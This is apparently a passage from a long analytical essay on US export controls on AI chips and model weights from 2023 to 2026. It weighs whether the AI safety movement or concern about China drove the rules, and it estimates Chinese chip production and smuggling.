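The control on model weights is the part of the rule closest to what safety advocates had proposed. In August 2023, Matheny argued in *The Washington Post* that AI regulation should start with the supply chain. RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023) summarizes his warning that a stolen or leaked model could end up in the wrong hands. He cited a Meta model that had leaked earlier that year without much harm. Estevez gave a similar reason for the rule, saying that model weights "can be stolen". He expected the next generation of models to help adversaries with cyberattacks and biological development.

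The rule exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. Anyone, including a Chinese company, can copy published weights, so both China hawks and people who mainly feared the spread of dangerous models would object to the exemption. It is therefore poor evidence for either motive.

The control on weights would also have had little immediate effect. Carnegie notes that no existing model met the threshold, that companies had a year to adjust to the security standards, and that the requirements were lighter than leaked drafts had suggested. The chip caps would have affected orders from May 2025, and they gave Nvidia its strongest reason to dislike the rule because they limited its sales. The caps came mainly from concerns about diversion to China and about where the largest clusters would be, so the most commercially important part of the rule was less connected to the safety movement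 than the control on weights was.

The Trump administration refused to enforce Biden's control on model weights, but it later imposed a stricter control on one model. In June 2026 BIS sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to its Claude Fable 5 model, even inside the United States, and the company took the model offline. The reason was apparently a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The AI Diffusion Rule had not stopped people from using American models over the internet. Wanting to restrict access to powerful models is evidently not a reliable sign that someone belongs to the safety movement.

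### Jobs at Anthropic

Chhabra became Anthropic's head of national security policy after leaving the government. Buchanan teaches at Johns Hopkins University and has disclosed that he also advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. Elizabeth Kelly, of the AI Safety Institute, also joined Anthropic. McGuire went to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Khan went to the Institute for Progress.

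Anthropic supported the AI Diffusion Rule, so it would naturally hire people who agreed with it. Chhabra's job there shows that he and Anthropic have similar views on China, which neither hides, but not that he got those views from the company. He already wanted to extend the American lead when he was in government, and he has credited Matt Pottinger, from the first Trump administration, with starting the work he continued.

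If an official had favored Anthropic in the hope of a job there, the rule should have been unusually good for the company. The caps would have left more chips for American buyers, which would have helped Anthropic but also its American competitors. The control on weights covered closed models like Anthropic's and exempted the open models that compete with them. One would not expect these terms in a rule written to please Anthropic, although the company did ask BIS to strengthen the rule.

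The evidence of influence is better for the period before Buchanan entered government. He told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal of AI's importance had been a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as developers use more data and computing power. Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic co-wrote the paper. Their research therefore helped convince Buchanan, later a White House adviser, that computing power was what mattered. But they persuaded him with measurements that other researchers could check, and he drew his own conclusions about China.

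Anthropic also had access to BIS. Estevez said he had talked with people at the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Inflection and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Intel to correct the 2022 thresholds. Nvidia had therefore been able to give its views on the earlier controls, though it complained that officials had drafted the AI Diffusion Rule in secret.

Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic raises a more reasonable concern about conflicts of interest. He invested in the company's first funding round in early 2021, while Open Philanthropy was paying for most of the Georgetown center's work. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. So while officials were discussing the rule, a major funder of the policy network still had a financial interest in a company that would support it.

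Tracing that interest to a decision is much harder. Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

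### Influence on the rule itself

The movement's funders helped build the institutions where several of the officials had worked, and its researchers helped spread the idea that computing power would determine who led in AI. In both ways, the movement influenced the people who made the rule. Showing that it influenced the text would require evidence that officials adopted a recommendation or changed a draft on outside advice.

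The best evidence of such a change points to industry. Michael Horowitz, who wrote a guide to the rule for the Council on Foreign Relations, told Breaking Defense (2025) he understood that officials had lengthened the comment period because of companies' concerns. Raimondo said she hoped the next administration would take "full advantage" of the 120-day period. An official trying to impose a secret agenda would have been very unlikely to invite Trump's team to reconsider the rule.

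On January 2, 2025, the House China committee, which had a Republican chairman, urged the Biden administration to go ahead with the rule. The rule therefore had political backing from people who wanted it because of China. Those who worked on it may not all have shared that motive, and McGuire has given an additional reason that safety advocates would recognize. The decision belonged to the administration, whose officials had their own reasons, and nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic made it for them.

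## Chip sales to China and the return of wider licensing

The officials who took over the chip controls in January 2025 had little patience with people who worried about AI. If broad controls existed only because of such worries, as the "doomer" charge implies, these officials should have been able to do without them. They tried for 18 months after announcing in May 2025 that they would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. Then, in November 2026, they extended licensing to five more countries and to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This is good evidence that people who don't fear AI can still take the problem of Chinese access through third countries seriously, though it doesn't prove that licensing works, since governments often return to policies that don't work.

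### Nvidia's H20

In April 2025, a month before it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the administration tightened the controls on China by telling Nvidia that the company would need a license to sell the H20 there. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit within Biden's 2023 limits, so the administration was now stricter on this chip than Biden's officials had been. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, the threshold for chips with its relatively low performance per square millimeter. But TPP leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The new requirement therefore covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its connections to other chips. Officials gave Nvidia a China hawk's reason for the change, which was that they were worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer.

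The Trump administration changed course within three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for chip sales to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from those sales, and said he had first asked for 20%.

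The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation implementing the revenue share.

The government's share of H20 revenue was also hard to defend as security policy. A payment to the US Treasury does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military, and if the chip would not help the military anyway, there was little reason to require a license. John Moolenaar, of the House China committee, worried that the government would now have an incentive to approve sales. The American-stack argument supports allowing sales, because an older chip might keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software without giving them the best hardware, but it does not justify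 the government taking a share.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so its TPP is the same:

15,832 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

In eight months, the administration had gone from blocking the H20 to allowing a chip with nearly seven times its TPP.

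The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in the January 2026 rule that moved such chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory can transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- It must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
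- Its total shipments of that chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before they leave.

The condition about American orders closely resembles the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had attacked in September as a revival of "doomer science fiction". Both were meant to keep Chinese orders from displacing American ones, though the bill was tougher because it would have made sellers offer the chips to Americans first. The White House had opposed the bill, and Congress dropped it a month before the administration adopted the condition for the chips it was about to let China buy.

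The 50% limit also changed which chips Nvidia could offer China. Nvidia had made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market. Because the policy limits a chip's sales to China to half of its American sales, Nvidia can only sell China chips that it also sells in the United States.

The limit depends on American demand. If American customers had received 200,000 H200s, Nvidia could apply for licenses to ship up to 100,000 to China, though BIS could still refuse any license. Those 100,000 chips would be about twice the 49,900 H100s that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let Poland import over three years under its national cap.

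The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to America before sending them to China. This lets the laboratory test them and the government collect its money. On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, but exempted chips for use in American data centers. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

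BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. An internet company in Hangzhou could get case-by-case review for H200s it installed in China, while its subsidiary in Singapore would expect a refusal. This makes more sense as a way to stop Chinese companies from building up computing power abroad, on top of what Washington had agreed to sell them, than as a policy mainly concerned with oversight. American inspectors have more trouble finding out who uses a chip in China than in Singapore.

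### China's reluctance to buy

China's government did not want its companies to depend on these chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and its finance chief said large orders had never materialized.

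Something similar happened with the H200. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents the chip was not permitted. Later that month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. Nvidia told investors in February that Washington had approved small amounts for Chinese customers but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them.

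This is a problem for the American-stack argument as it applies to China, because the argument depends on customers buying American chips when they can and then finding it hard to switch. China's government saw that dependence as a danger and was willing to make its companies accept worse or scarcer hardware to avoid it. Nvidia's supporters can plausibly answer that Beijing learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers, but lifting the controls did not restore the old relationship.

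Chinese companies still wanted the chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that the black market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300s had climbed to $2.8 million and that Chinese companies were running short of both chips they could legally buy and chips they could rent abroad. Renting became increasingly important because it gave them access to Nvidia's newest hardware without a license or smuggling.

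### Four bills in Congress

Many members of Congress thought the administration was being too generous. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to require licenses for using controlled chips over a network. BIS had advised companies in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

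The AI OVERWATCH Act responded more directly to the H200 decision. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted Congress to be able to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with large arms sales. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2, less than a week after the January rule took effect.

Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act targeted smuggling. The MATCH Act, introduced in spring 2026, concerns the machines that make chips. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan a deadline for matching American restrictions on sales to China, and Washington would extend its own controls if they missed it. None of the four bills had become law when BIS issued its November rule.

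Republicans led these efforts while their own party held the White House, and both votes were lopsided. A network of effective altruists might have helped a few offices with drafting, but it could hardly have secured 369 votes in the House. Most of those 369 members plainly found the argument about China persuasive.

### The administration's course in 2026

David Sacks left his job as White House AI adviser in March 2026 and became a co-chair of the president's council on science and technology. Over the following months, the administration did more to oversee AI but also kept loosening some controls, so his departure is not a good explanation for all of the added oversight.

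The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that BIS had to issue its May 31 guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries because of a side effect of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for these subsidiaries to a different section of the regulations, so when officials promised not to enforce the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. The administration therefore had to rely on the text of a rule it had publicly disowned.

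In June, BIS sent the letter that restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It covered only one model, so it was much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, but Anthropic could not have predicted it from a published threshold. Nvidia's complaint that officials had drafted the AI Diffusion Rule in secret applies at least as well to a private letter.

In July, however, the administration loosened chip controls, letting the United Arab Emirates' government and several listed companies buy chips without a license. In September it took steps toward a hotline with China for AI incidents. By November, an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal agencies' writing, so BIS's latest rule refers to "SI semiconductors". Officials were no longer treating powerful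 AI as science fiction, though the new name doesn't show that they had come to fear it.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its long-promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19, 2026, when the Federal Register published it at 91 FR 74970. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, and the company later reinstated him. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the controversy around him. The controversy may have affected the timing, but it is unlikely to have led to the rule itself, which contains 30 pages of detailed regulation, some of which lawyers had been expecting.

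The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Sacks had blamed people from Biden's White House for the AI Diffusion Rule, but Trump's own appointees led the departments responsible for this one.

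#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or with a parent there. BIS considers applications case by case. It defined "significant" as more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

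At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. But a smaller model is well within reach. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, in about 2.8 million hours of work by H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. Dividing that work among 758 chips gives:

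2,800,000 ÷ 758 ÷ 24 ≈ 154 days

A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips in one place to train a model like V3 in about five months, without anyone needing a license.

BIS applied the limit to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes as sites networked to work as a unit. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for running copies of a finished model.

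The rule avoids the old advice about cloud computing by regulating the chips instead of the connection. Suppose a Malaysian company imports 5,000 H100s for local customers and a year later agrees to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The chips stay where they are, but the change in who benefits now counts as a new use, so the Malaysian company needs a license. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

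BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it judged that they did not pose the same threat. The exemption spares a good deal of ordinary business from the controls, but it may be hard to enforce. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and the data center's owner may not be able to tell which they are being used for.

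A week before BIS announced these limits, Downing reported that Nvidia was imposing its own quota, which required its cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. If the quota was measured in chips, a data center with 10,000 H100s could still have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers, which is more than six times the government's threshold and a large enough cluster to concern security hawks.

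Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already served Chinese companies. Operators have reason to complain if officials now suggest that some of that business was illegal, after advising since 2009 that the regulations did not cover cloud access.

#### Five more countries

Companies now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The bureau also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

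American companies and their subsidiaries can receive chips in the five countries without a license, as long as exporters file monthly reports. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to them. Amazon could fill a data center in Malaysia with Nvidia chips under this exemption, but it would need a license to supply a Chinese developer with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s from that data center.

The rule also tightened the checks on chip factories, which must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't. BIS removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is based in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. Otherwise, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip might have one made through a design firm in Singapore.

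### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally ended the uncertainty that had begun in May 2025. A year before the November rule took effect, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office to decide whether the press release announcing the rescission was itself legally a rule. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about a regulation that had not been formally repealed.

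BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, the national caps and the low-volume exception. It also deleted entry 4E091, the control on model weights, along with the foreign direct product rule that extended that control to weights produced abroad. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), reports that BIS also removed the definition of "model weights" from the regulations.

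Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the exception for companies that receive chips to develop or manufacture them, as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that reach, a chip made in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia might have fallen outside the new requirement.

| Feature | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that need a license | All, with exceptions, including one for 18 partners | Roughly those covered in 2023, plus five |
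| National caps | About 49,900 H100s for each middle-group country | None |
| Small orders in the middle group | About 1,700 H100s a year without a license | Exception removed |
| American cloud companies abroad | At most 25% of their computing power outside the favored group and 7% in any one country there | No such shares; exempt in the five new countries if exporters report monthly |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Limits mainly on training the most advanced models | License above about 758 H100s |
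| Model weights | License for closed models above 10^26 operations | Control removed |
| Chips made abroad | Covered worldwide | Still covered worldwide |

For most of the world, the new rule is much less restrictive. A Polish or Indian company can buy any number of H100s, provided it does not rent too many to Chinese customers. The geographic limits that American cloud companies disliked are also gone.

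Buyers in the five listed countries may find it stricter in one respect. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian university could have bought 100 H100s without a license by signing a certificate. That exception is gone, so the university now apparently needs a license. Officials may grant it easily, but small buyers were the ones Biden's officials had tried hardest to avoid burdening.

The November rule's terms for American companies weaken another part of the doomer charge, because they suggest that a government can favor American cloud companies without influence from effective altruists. Sacks and others had suspected Biden's officials of wanting a few large companies to control AI. The AI Diffusion Rule did favor large American cloud providers over local competitors, but it limited how much they could build abroad. The November rule exempts American companies outright in the five new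 countries, while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license. Gayed, who welcomes this as good for American business, calls it a "clean carve-out".

The two administrations differed less in their aims than in their methods. BIS wrote that it wanted to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Like Biden's officials, it listed the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. It dropped the caps on friendly countries and the license for model weights, which had most to do with the spread of AI in general, and kept or strengthened the controls aimed at China. This is roughly what one would expect if the concern about China was real and did not depend on the fear of AI.

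### Two ways to read the return of licensing

Gayed regards the November rule as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, while Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend, "in fits and starts", toward more controls since October 2022. Both are partly right, because the law became much less restrictive than the AI Diffusion Rule's text, but BIS had never enforced that text, and the new rule was considerably stricter than what exporters had actually faced the week before.

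Sacks can fairly say that the administration managed without the most ambitious parts of Biden's plan. It did not need to ration chips in Poland or set a worldwide limit on American cloud companies, and it responded to a problem in particular countries with controls on those countries. Defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule can reply that Biden's officials had predicted the problem, and that Trump's officials acted on it only after another 18 months, during which data centers in Southeast Asia could acquire large numbers of American chips.

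Which side looks better in a few years depends partly on whether the list of countries stays short. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that smugglers would probably move to other countries if Washington tightened controls country by country. The administration allowed for this by letting the commerce secretary add countries to the list. If the secretary has to keep adding them, the controls could gradually cover much of the AI Diffusion Rule's middle group, though without the rule's caps.

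Republican hawks were pleased with the rule. Moolenaar welcomed it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That applies only to the most advanced chips, since the January rule still allows Nvidia to apply to sell China the H200.

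The rental market reacted within days. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported on November 25 that prices were falling and quoted the head of Liquid Compute, who said Asian data centers were trying to "broker" their computing power into the United States. Prices can fall for other reasons, and one executive's account covers only part of the market. But if Asian operators do replace Chinese customers with American ones, it will suggest that Chinese and American customers had been competing for the same chips, which Nvidia denied when it fought the GAIN AI Act. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment to BIS, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP threshold to be one of the main points of dispute.

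## Whether the controls slowed China or strengthened its chip industry

A factual disagreement over what the controls have done to China underlies the argument about doomers. Jensen Huang and David Sacks expect restrictions to speed up China's development of substitutes for American chips, and expect sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on the United States. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Huang calling the controls "a failure" that had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to advance. Defenders of the controls expect China to stay short of computing power for years because it cannot make enough good chips.

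Both could be right. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who expect tighter rules to limit access to advanced computing and who also think the shift to domestic chips could speed up. So a growing Chinese chip industry is not enough to make the policy self-defeating. For that, the controls would have to add more computing power than they take away:

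computing power gained from extra Chinese chips > computing power lost from missing foreign chips

In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) suggests judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models and its share of the AI infrastructure market.

### Chinese chip production

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC makes most of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder. These numbers overstate what China could make on its own, because Huawei had got around the export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, from TSMC.

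SMIC has since expanded. A conservative estimate by SemiAnalysis put its advanced capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But SMIC gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC, and Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Huawei still planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

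Memory is now the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping some from a supplier it did not name. In September, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Rising prices count against the theory that Huawei will soon supply whichever countries Washington turns away.

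The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

This gives a rough upper limit for one side of the inequality. Suppose the controls are responsible for all the chips Huawei will make in 2026, and that all other Chinese chipmakers together match Huawei. The controls would then have added computing power equal to at most 8% of Nvidia's output. They still reduced China's total computing power if free trade would have given China more than that amount beyond the foreign chips it now gets. This seems likely given the demand for AI, but smuggled and rented chips make the loss smaller and the conclusion less certain.

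The answer could also change, since Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow through 2030, after which the weaker performance of each Huawei chip would become the main limit. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. The value of that delay depends on whether and when AI becomes decisive. The central question in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2025) is whether transformative AI will arrive within two to three years or take a decade or more.

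### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang's main evidence is Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. In May 2025 he said it had fallen from 95% to 50% since President Biden took office. He later said on a podcast that it had "dropped to zero" and that giving up the market had "already largely backfired", according to PC Gamer's *'In China we have now dropped to zero'*.

Other figures suggest a smaller but still very large fall. The research firm Bernstein, cited in Park's *The Great Decoupling*, put Nvidia's share at 39% in 2024 and projected 8% for 2026, with Huawei at about 50%. "Zero" also seems inconsistent with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months through July 2026, about 7% of its total (Parekh 2026, *AI*), though some of that may come from products other than AI chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on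 China's AI chip market*, also expects Chinese suppliers to keep gaining share, helped by Beijing's push for self-reliance.

Market share is a reasonable measure of what Nvidia lost in China, but a poor one of what China gained. Suppose China buys 100 chips a year, 95 from Nvidia and five from Huawei. If Washington then blocks Nvidia's sales and Huawei doubles its output to ten, Huawei's share rises from 5% to 100%, but China's supply falls by 90%. A defender of the controls could call this a success, and Huang could use the same figures to call it a disaster.

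The fall in market share supports Huang's argument about dependence on American technology, since developers who have moved to Huawei's software are less likely to come back. But Beijing has discouraged purchases even when Washington allowed them, so American sellers cannot create this dependence alone.

Relying on American chips also does not make people rely on American AI. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. A data center in Malaysia can run entirely on Nvidia chips while its customers build products on a Chinese model.

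### The gap between models

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader text ranking, at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks called the result "concerning" and blamed American policy, including bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

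Kimi K3 is good evidence that the controls did not keep Chinese companies far behind. It is weaker evidence on whether China has enough chips, since a company can put most of its computing power into one excellent model and have little left for experiments or for serving customers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. DeepSeek was better supplied than most Chinese AI companies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that DeepSeek's parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began.

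Chinese companies' actions are more informative than their statements. Parekh, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes ByteDance as the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware at one Malaysian cloud company. Renting on this scale suggests that ByteDance could not get all the chips it wanted in China, although companies also rent abroad for other reasons, such as serving foreign users.

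Parekh estimates the American lead in late 2026 at three to six months and thinks it could grow to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure. Both link the expected widening to new limits on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Since Washington and the American AI companies tightened both limits at about the same time, a wider gap in 2027 would not show how much the chip limits contributed.

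Moonshot may also have used chips that the controls were supposed to keep out. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, which Moonshot disputes. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found technical traces of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If Kimi K3 depended on smuggled chips, its success points to weak enforcement and suggests that Huawei's chips were not yet good or plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's.

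### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most transparent attempt to count smuggled chips. It estimates the same flow at two points, diversion and resale. The diversion estimate adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, discounts doubtful allegations, and scales up for undetected cases. Its median assumption is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one handles.

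| Method | Median, through 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | about 530,000 H100 equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's total computing power. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than half.

The diversion estimate depends heavily on two cases, which make up nearly nine-tenths of the documented total of 282,000 H100 equivalents. The alleged diversion of servers made by the American company Supermicro accounts for about 141,000, and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, accounts for 111,000. A Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, but Grunewald notes that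 it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were diverted, which is one reason its range is so wide. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

Physical and documentary evidence confirms that banned chips reach China but covers far smaller amounts. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a data center in China linked to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive suspected of spying for Beijing, had installed a rack of GB300s. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, found at least 56 restricted chips in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, most of which had ties to the government and the defense industry. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about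 $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Kondi says these findings almost certainly understate the total. Her findings also give some support to the official military reason for the controls, since defense-linked buyers evidently wanted the chips.

Chinese companies also rent access to chips. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that they would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November rule restricting such rentals. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

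### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

The largest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, wrote on December 4 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An earlier article, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, says that this leaves out the weaker chips Nvidia designed to fit within the rules. At 2 kilowatts per chip, as in the estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus, the total is:

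1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 = 750,000 chips

At 1 kilowatt per chip, the total would be 1.5 million chips, the figure in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.

The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own database of chip production and shipments, which it sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues support the estimate with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because when a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. So the gap shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries.

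That is legal for ordinary servers, which share a customs category with AI servers. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to prices. Dividing the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server. Memory also became more expensive in 2026, but that could hardly explain such a price. They put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If a typical unit costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that comes to:

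$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips

220,000 × 2 kilowatts = 0.44 gigawatts

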